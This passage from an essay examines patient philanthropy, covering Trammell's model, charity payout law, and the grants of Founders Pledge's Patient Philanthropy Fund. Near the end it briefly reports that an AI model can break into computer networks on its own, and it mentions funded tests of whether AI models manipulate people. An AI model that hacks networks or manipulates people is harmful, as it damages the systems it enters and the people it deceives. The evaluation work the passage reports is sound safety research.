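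A fund can also keep serving its original purpose after the need has shrunk. ScotsCare, a charity founded some 400 years ago for poor Scots in London, may now have more money than it needs to help them. Trammell said it was hard to know whether its founder cared about Scots in particular or only about an urgent problem of the time. A donor who is certain of a simple moral theory can write it into the charter and make it easy to sue trustees who depart from it, but a less certain donor has to let the trustees reconsider the fund's aims and risk their doing so badly. Trammell mentioned the philosopher William MacAskill's suggestion to replace the members of a governing committee one at a time. Wiblin thought that trustees drawn from a living intellectual community would be more likely to change their minds for good reasons.

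### What the law allows

Bouchard reports that the philosopher David Thorstad holds patient philanthropy to be illegal in most Western democracies. The closest American law comes to forbidding it is the payout minimum for private foundations, which must generally distribute about 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that earns 7% a year after inflation can still grow by about 2% a year, but in a century it becomes only about seven times as large, instead of 868 times as large if it paid out nothing. A patient funder who would prefer to spend 0.2% a year has to spend 25 times as much, which is why the freedom to wait was worth so much to him in Trammell's model.

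Donors can avoid the rule by using a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity that legally owns the money but in practice follows the donor's advice about where to give it. The donor gets the full tax deduction when the money goes into the account (Galle 2016, *Pay It Forward?*). The sponsor often counts as a public charity, so the rules for private foundations don't apply. In June 2021, Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced the Accelerating Charitable Efforts (ACE) Act, which would have imposed payout requirements on these accounts, which then held almost $150 billion. Trammell used the bill to show why his model mattered. Critics saw money withheld from charity, but one would also expect patient donors to spend slowly when their causes have impatient funders. Congress did not pass the bill. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* still objects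 that donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement and that their sponsors earn fees for keeping the money invested.

In other respects American law favours waiting, and Galle (2021) concludes in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* that the law "strongly encourages philanthropies to save rather than spend". Galle points out that a donor receives the same deduction whether the charity spends the gift this year or in several centuries, and that investment earnings are almost untaxed in the meantime. In more than a dozen states, the law presumes that managers have acted imprudently if they spend more than about 7% of a charity's assets in a year. Using over 200,000 yearly observations of foundations, Galle found that these state laws had significantly slowed spending.

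English law is more mixed. It is the source of the rule against perpetuities, which usually stops people from controlling property long after their death, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Dead Billionaires Whose Foundations Are Thriving Today Can Thank Henry VIII* explains. Charities are the main exception, and some have lasted for centuries. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that British charitable trusts have a legally enforceable mission and no 5% rule, and that a proposal to introduce one had failed within the previous decade. He did not mention the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009, which generally stops a charitable trust from adding income to its capital after 21 years. Dividends and interest count as income, but a rise in share prices does not, so a trust can still grow after that.

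Thorstad's claim is therefore wrong about the United States and too strong for England, though it could be right about other countries. He would be right to make the narrower claim that a donor can't put money in an American private foundation and leave all of it untouched for a century.

The law could also change. Galle wants Congress to raise the payout minimum and extend similar rules to donor-advised funds. He argues that a charity that waits loses the chance to learn from its early successes and failures, and that a donor's instructions fit society's needs less well over time. He also found that foundations' wealth was growing more than three times as fast as earlier, industry-funded studies had suggested. Charitable money will therefore be less scarce in the future, so a dollar saved for later does less good. Trammell's theory similarly implies that the gain from waiting shrinks as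 patient money accumulates. But Galle accepts that charities should save for crises, as long as they are free to spend heavily when one comes.

Other critics object to the power that such funds would have. O'Connor, in *Philanthropy and global (dis)order*, quotes a description of big philanthropy as "unaccountable, non-transparent, donor-directed, perpetual, and tax-subsidised". Fortune's *Philanthropy's best kept secret* (2026) asks whether a foundation still making its decisions in 2075 is an example of stewardship or of deferral. Some very large donors have instead chosen to spend their money sooner. McKey (2025), in *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary*, notes that Bill Gates plans to close his foundation by 2045 after spending $200 billion. Bouchard guesses that patient foundations would almost certainly contribute to plutocracy if they grew as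 large as simple extrapolation suggests, and that even countries like England would almost certainly outlaw them before they got that large.

When Wiblin and Lempel raised the danger of one group taking control, Trammell agreed that it was a risk for anyone who did not share the group's values. He concluded that people of every outlook should think about saving, because otherwise those who do save will decide what happens. That is sensible advice for donors, but it doesn't help people who have nothing to save or who are not yet born. For example, if a landowner sells a patient investor the rights to her land in the distant future, the people who will live there have no say in the sale.

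### Lives saved now and in a century

Bouchard also tested patient philanthropy by calculating how many lives it would save. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities can save a life for $3,000 to $5,500, so $10 billion spent now would save at least 1.82 million people. Invested at 7% for a hundred years, the same money grows to $8.68 trillion. Bouchard supposes that by then the poorest countries are as rich per person as the United States is today, and that saving a life there costs $7.5 million, the figure Bouchard uses for America now. The fund would then save only 1.16 million people, or 36% fewer.

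The result depends mostly on the future cost of saving a life. If that cost rises from $5,500 to $7.5 million in a century, it grows about 7.5% a year, slightly faster than the fund's 7% return. If it reached only $4.8 million, waiting would do as well as giving now, and at $1 million, waiting would save 8.7 million people. But a 7% return is generous. At 5%, the fund would save only about 175,000 people at Bouchard's figure of $7.5 million per life. Bouchard acknowledges that the comparison is highly sensitive to how fast poor countries grow.

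Trammell replied in the comments that this did not address his argument, which never singled out a hundred years. He holds that as long as the beneficiaries are impatient, giving at some later date will probably be better than giving today, at least until patient donors supply much of the money for them. He wrote that this can be true even if there is a significant yearly risk of expropriation, interest rates sometimes fall below growth, and giving now is better than waiting exactly a century.

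Bouchard's own figures illustrate the reply. The hundredth year is the worst time for the fund to be compared with giving now, because poor countries have just finished catching up and the cost of saving a life has just stopped rising unusually fast. If the cost then rises by 2% a year while the fund still earns 7%, the fund overtakes the original gift about ten years later. With Trammell's 0.5% yearly risk of loss, this takes about 22 years. At a 5% return with no risk of loss, it takes about 80. So the conclusion that giving now is better holds in the hundredth year but eventually fails, provided the fund survives and nothing else removes the chance to help.

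Bouchard also asked whether the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, should stop and put its money in an index fund. Trammell's advice doesn't imply this, because it concerns only what to do with the next dollar. Bouchard anticipated that answer and asked how anyone could know that enough money already goes to bed nets. The best amount might be a tenth of the present one or a hundred times as much, and it would be a strange coincidence if it were exactly what donors now give. Trammell's claim requires only that present funding be at least as high as a patient donor would choose. But he needs evidence of this for each cause, which general facts about human impatience can't supply.

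Gifts made now may also do more good as time passes, through the lives they save, the scientific knowledge they produce and the supporters they attract. Wiblin suggested that building a movement could bring in money faster than the stock market. Trammell counts such fundraising as a form of investment, but only if the recruits are also willing to wait, because the growth stops if they spend everything the following year. He added that investors help to create new wealth, whereas fundraisers mostly redirect money that people might have used well anyway. Wiblin worried that a group that only recruited would look like a Ponzi scheme and might forget how to do anything useful. Trammell agreed that it should take some good opportunities along the way, partly to learn from them.

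Trammell judges any such use of money by whether its benefits grow faster than the interest rate. If they don't, the donor can invest first and pay for more of the same work later. He was wary of people who call all their spending an investment without making this comparison, and he admitted that he had not made it for his own research.

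## How the research shaped the fund, and where the fund departs from it

Founders Pledge is a charity that helps entrepreneurs donate part of what they earn from their companies. On 9 January 2020, two months before 80,000 Hours released Trammell's interview, Founders Pledge announced that it was considering a long-term investment fund for its members, with the working title "Legacy Fund". The fund could invest for centuries or even millennia. The staff credited Trammell's early work on patient philanthropy and an essay by MacAskill on whether we live at the most influential time in history.

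The Patient Philanthropy Fund opened on 27 October 2021, after nearly two years of preparation, with $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Trammell's working paper on public goods did not appear until 2021, so his first drafts must have prompted the project. In *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, Founders Pledge said that Trammell's research had inspired its own, and that it created the fund because it knew of no existing one to recommend. Trammell joined the first management committee and is still a member.

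### What Founders Pledge expected to gain by waiting

Before the fund launched, Sjir Hoeijmakers wrote *Investing to give* (2020) for Founders Pledge, estimating how much more good a donor would do by waiting ten years to give. His imaginary donor, Mary, has $1 million and cares equally about people whenever they live. He multiplied three factors: how much her money grows, how likely the money and its purpose are to survive, and how much more or less good a dollar does after ten years. He estimated a 70% chance that Mary does more good by waiting, and that waiting does nine times as much good on average, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to almost 40 times.

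A stock index has typically doubled in a decade before inflation, so most of the ninefold gain must come from the third factor. Most of the experts Hoeijmakers surveyed expected researchers to learn a lot about how to help the long-term future, and many saw a real chance that a dollar would become more than ten times as effective. The average gain was only 2.1 times for a donor who wanted to help people alive today, a goal that researchers have studied for much longer.

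Hoeijmakers treated other people's impatience as a separate, theoretical argument. Trammell had put impatience first and learning second, so the estimate behind the fund reversed his order. The estimate also depended on a survey that Hoeijmakers himself thought had important limitations. He thought a dollar would plausibly do less good in ten years only if other effective donors brought in money faster than researchers found better uses for it.

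### Saving for a pivotal moment

Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live at the hinge of history, because the next few centuries will decide whether humanity destroys itself with its technology or survives for a very long time. MacAskill questioned this in his 2019 essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* Wiblin summarised the argument in his interview with Trammell: humanity could last another million centuries, so before looking at any evidence we should give this century about a one-in-a-million chance of being the most pivotal. Evidence might raise that to one in a thousand or even one in a hundred, but people tend to overrate their own time, so we should never be confident that this century is the most pivotal.

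Toby Ord and Carl Shulman, among others, replied that the starting probability should be much higher for earlier centuries than for later ones, because people in earlier centuries can influence later ones, and extinction would leave nobody to make decisions afterwards. Wiblin thought the replies might justify starting at 1% and ending at 10%.

Trammell thinks donors have made too much of this dispute. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the importance of different times rises and falls, and that a donor might save for a key battle in a third world war or for the constitutional convention after it. A decision counts as pivotal only if its effects last and people can roughly foresee them. One of his examples was the early Christian councils, which settled questions such as whether converts had to be circumcised and so affected billions of people.

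Even if the next 400 years were all equally pivotal, Trammell would still invest, because the fund would have far more to spend in year 350. The case for spending now requires this year or this decade to stand out, but not to be the most important time in all of history. Because a fund can lose its money or its purpose, Trammell thought it would be enough for this century to be the most important of the next ten. With the 2% yearly gain and 0.5% yearly risk of loss used earlier, a dollar held for a century is expected to do about 4.5 times as much good, so a donor should prefer today's opportunities to those a century from now only if they are more than 4.5 times as good.

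Trammell added that interest rates should partly reflect a pivotal moment that everyone can see coming. If a world government were about to write its constitution, many people would borrow to hire lobbyists, and lenders who waited would earn high interest. Wiblin asked whether rates had jumped during the Cuban missile crisis. Trammell thought they had not risen much, partly because people did not know how great the danger was. He also thought money could have done little to change the outcome, which depended on the American president and other leaders. This is a problem for any fund that saves for emergencies, since it may have nothing useful to spend money on at some of the most important moments.

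COVID-19 arrived after the interview but before its release, and the hosts asked Trammell whether patient donors should now spend. He thought they probably shouldn't, because he expected most of the damage to come within a few years, so governments and impatient donors would be willing to pay for whatever could help. He advised patient donors to wait until they were rich enough to prepare better for similar crises, or until a crisis came with unusually long-lasting effects.

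### The rules and the reasons for them

The middle column of the table gives the reasons Founders Pledge has stated for the fund's main rules. The last column is an inference from Trammell's arguments.

| Rule | Stated reason | Likely link with Trammell's work |
|---|---|---|
| Invest by default in a low-fee global stock index fund | Long-term growth | The return on investment is what rewards a patient donor |
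| Make yearly grants of under 1% until an exceptional opportunity comes | Practice, a track record, openness with donors, encouragement to others | Nearly all the money stays invested |
| Let a committee of experts decide | They know how to time grants | Later trustees will know more, though their values may drift |
| Start as a trust inside a UK charity | Founders Pledge can develop the fund before it becomes independent | The American payout minimum doesn't apply |
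| Broaden the investments at $10 million | Private equity becomes practical at about that size | Large, patient investors can earn more than the market |
| Become independent at $100 million or after ten years | The fund could pay for itself and would be too large a responsibility for Founders Pledge's board | A fund meant to last for centuries shouldn't depend on one young charity |

The investment rule fits the theory only loosely. Trammell uses a low-risk interest rate, while stocks return more on average because they can fall sharply. Founders Pledge had counted this extra return as a separate reason to invest, since a donor with a very long horizon may be able to bear losses that an ordinary saver can't. Its 2024 report on the fund linked to Vanguard's FTSE Global All Cap index fund.

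At the launch, Founders Pledge said the fund would become independent after ten years only if it held at least $10 million by then. The fund's page now gives the ten-year timeline but not the minimum.

### Five years of small grants

On 22 November 2026, Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page showed $3,249,320 invested. The original $1 million would have had to earn about 26% a year to reach that sum alone, so much of the increase must have come from later gifts. Most of them probably arrived early. Founders Pledge described a $2,000 grant in 2022 as around 0.1% of the fund, which implies that the fund already held roughly $2 million. It has grown by about 12% a year since then, which is possible without new gifts because a global stock index can return that much in good years.

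If the fund earns 7% a year from now on and receives nothing more, it will hold about $4.5 million when the ten years end in October 2031. It would reach $10 million in about 2043 and $100 million in about 2077. The fund will therefore need new donors to become independent in 2031, unless Founders Pledge has dropped the minimum.

The fund's grants come to about $12,000 in total.

| Year | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
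|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Peace and Security Funders Group | An analysis of funding for nuclear security | $2,000 |
| 2023 | Emerging Challenges Fund | Knowledge and opportunities for reducing existential risk | $2,000 |
| 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | UK policy on extreme risks from AI and biotechnology | $2,600 |
| 2025 | METR | Measuring how capable AI systems are of working on their own | $5,393 |

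The grant to METR, which tests AI systems and tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, was about 0.17% of the fund. In November 2026 the page listed no grant for that year. In a summary of its 2025 report, Founders Pledge wrote that "a quiet year is exactly what safeguarding the long-term future looks like".

Inside Philanthropy (2021) found it "jarring" that the new fund planned to spend almost nothing for a very long time. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, has removed the fund from its list of recommendations but still accepts donations to it on its website. The removal was procedural, as the list now includes only programmes recommended by evaluators that Giving What We Can's researchers have investigated and chosen to rely on (*Patient Philanthropy Fund* page).

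### An event instead of a date

Under Trammell's model, a patient funder should wait to spend until its money is a large share of the cause's funding, while the fund waits for "an extraordinary time, need, or opportunity". If an extraordinary opportunity came while the fund was still small, it would spend heavily before reaching the model's spending point. It could also go on investing long after that point if no such opportunity ever came.

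Hoeijmakers called the fund's approach "watch then pounce" and thought a limited amount of money could achieve most of its value. That view makes a small fund more reasonable but weakens the link with Trammell's thousand-year plans.

The model also leaves out the fund's main purpose, reducing the risk of extinction. Wiblin found it odd that a 1% yearly chance of extinction should make so little difference to when a donor spends, and he and Trammell worked out why. Suppose rays from space had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, and nobody could build a defence. A donor's gain from waiting would fall by at most one percentage point. If a defence were possible, funding it this year might be extremely valuable. The defence would also protect people in every later year, whereas the model's public good benefits people only in the year when funders pay for it.

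The fund follows Trammell's theory most closely in its first grant. The MacArthur Foundation, a major funder of nuclear security, was leaving the field, and the committee asked Founders Pledge's researchers whether the fund should respond. In *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*, Founders Pledge named responding to such an exit as one possible use of the fund, which is much like the handover in Trammell's model. The researchers thought $2,000 for a nuclear organisation would be mostly symbolic, so they recommended paying Alex Toma, the head of the Peace and Security Funders Group, to study the gap.

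Toma estimated the shortfall at about $5 million a year after 2023 if no other major funder arrived. She argued that some organisations had survived on "philanthropic life support" for years and that the field might be healthier without them. Founders Pledge concluded that a patient donor who steps in can reshape a field as well as rescue it. But the fund's entire $3.2 million would cover that shortfall for less than eight months.

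Bouchard argues that nobody needs a special fund for emergencies, since donors can invest their own money until one comes, and foundations and governments can redirect theirs. This is a fair objection while the fund is so small, because a large foundation can give more than $3.2 million in a single grant. A shared fund is more useful to donors who can't follow several fields themselves, or who want the money to last beyond their lifetimes. Its money is also harder to divert to other worthy causes than a foundation's ordinary budget, provided the committee keeps to its rules.

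### Is AI the moment to spend?

Rapid progress in AI is the obvious candidate for the moment the fund was built for. In the 2020 interview, Trammell agreed that people who expect AI to transform society within about a decade should spend a lot now, because AI might kill everyone or make the world so rich that later donors have no problems left to solve. But he also thought AI could favour saving by raising investment returns, giving later donors better uses for their money and making institutions stable enough to keep their promises for centuries. He found the choice between spending and saving ambiguous if the change was more than a decade away.

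The risk that savings will become worthless is not enough reason for a very patient donor to spend now. If there is a 50% chance that AI makes saved money worthless within ten years, the expected value of any later gift falls by half. At a gain of 2% a year, waiting another 35 years makes up for that. But waiting longer can't make up for a missed chance to influence how AI turns out, so the case for spending now depends mainly on whether money can influence that today.

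Founders Pledge evidently thinks it can. It also runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which gives continually. In Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), Sammy Martin reports that this fund directed over $1 million to projects on the risks of advanced AI in those six months, because the risks "are no longer hypothetical". He points out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos can break into computer networks on its own. The largest grant, $500,000, went to the research group FAR.AI for tests of whether AI models will manipulate people. The European Union's AI Office needed such tests before it gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, so the same money would have been less useful a year later. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had received $2,600 from the patient fund in 2024, received $100,000 to help defend Britain's AI safety institutions while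 they were politically vulnerable.

The two funds can reasonably differ on when to spend, since they serve donors with different beliefs. In *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together*, Founders Pledge described two imaginary donors who both worry about AI. Alex thinks that future systems will resemble present ones and that current safety research is promising, so Alex gives 80% to the active fund and 20% to the patient one. Bo thinks that future systems will be fundamentally different, that today's research may not help with them, and that a sudden breakthrough could require enormous sums at short notice, so Bo reverses the split. The progress of 2026 counts against part of Bo's view, since regulators already have specific tests to buy and too little capacity to run them, but it doesn't show that later opportunities will be worse.

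Bo's plan also assumes that money can buy results quickly. Wiblin pointed out in 2020 that some research has to come before other research, so a donor who expects a crisis in thirty years may need to start paying for work well before it. Trammell thought ordinary diminishing returns accounted for most of this problem, and that it was a reason to spend a small share each year. The patient fund does spend a small share, but $5,393 is too little to build up much expertise.

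Trammell now works largely on the economics of AI, at Stanford and as a senior researcher at Epoch AI, but he has not abandoned the argument for patience. In December 2025, Bouchard asked him what someone would have to assume about transformative AI for that argument to fail. Trammell replied that he had tried to weigh such speculative considerations in his longer document, and that they probably did not outweigh the central point about impatience, though they might.

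That same week he and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay that gives patient investors a further reason to hold on to their money. It considers a world in which machines can do all work. At present, when people save more, interest rates fall and wages rise, because extra machines are of little use without workers. After full automation this would no longer happen. Nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, and nearly all wealth would eventually belong to those who were already rich, saved the most and invested for the long run. Trammell and Patel set no date for this but say it is likely to come soon if forecasters and AI developers are right.

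A donor who wants any influence in such a world would need to own capital before it arrives. But the fund is badly placed to do this. *Capital in the 22nd Century* also predicts that the fastest-growing companies will often be private and open mainly to large investors, while the fund holds an index of listed shares and won't broaden its investments until it has $10 million. The essay's main remedy for inequality, a steep worldwide tax on capital, could also apply to patient funds unless governments exempted them.

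The money that AI company staff are expected to give away could matter more to the fund than any of this. Ransohoff (2026) writes in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that hundreds of billions of dollars will soon become available. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI is worth about $220 billion, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If 1% of the OpenAI Foundation's stake went to reducing existential risk, that would be nearly 700 times what the Patient Philanthropy Fund holds.

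In a debate about these gifts on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, one commenter wrote that Trammell's advice had "aged very well", because if people had followed it, much of the money from FTX might have been set aside. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruist causes until it collapsed in 2022. Another commenter replied that the FTX Future Fund had awarded only about $150 million to $200 million, and that creditors could have reclaimed a lot of it, especially if it was still unspent. The FTX case is weak support for patience, because saving money obtained by fraud would not have made it safe.

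A different commenter said they would be furious to learn that a charity they supported was investing their gift instead of using it. That objection doesn't apply to the Patient Philanthropy Fund, whose donors know what it does. A more relevant worry is that organisations hoping for gifts from AI company staff may hesitate to criticise the industry or to support a pause in AI development. If that happens, a fund with other sources of money could pay for work that those organisations are afraid to take on, which would be a reason to keep some money in reserve.

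But the expected gifts mostly strengthen the case for spending soon. If spending on AI safety is about to grow much faster than invested money, each dollar should do more good before the increase than after it, a possibility Hoeijmakers raised in 2020. The new money may come later than people expect, or go elsewhere. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that most newly rich AI donors will put their shares in a donor-advised fund, take the tax deduction and postpone deciding where to give. A sceptic in the forum debate expected any Anthropic billionaires to choose their own charities. If these donors do hold back, a small fund has longer to pay for work that nobody else is funding, but it gains from the delay only if it spends before they do.
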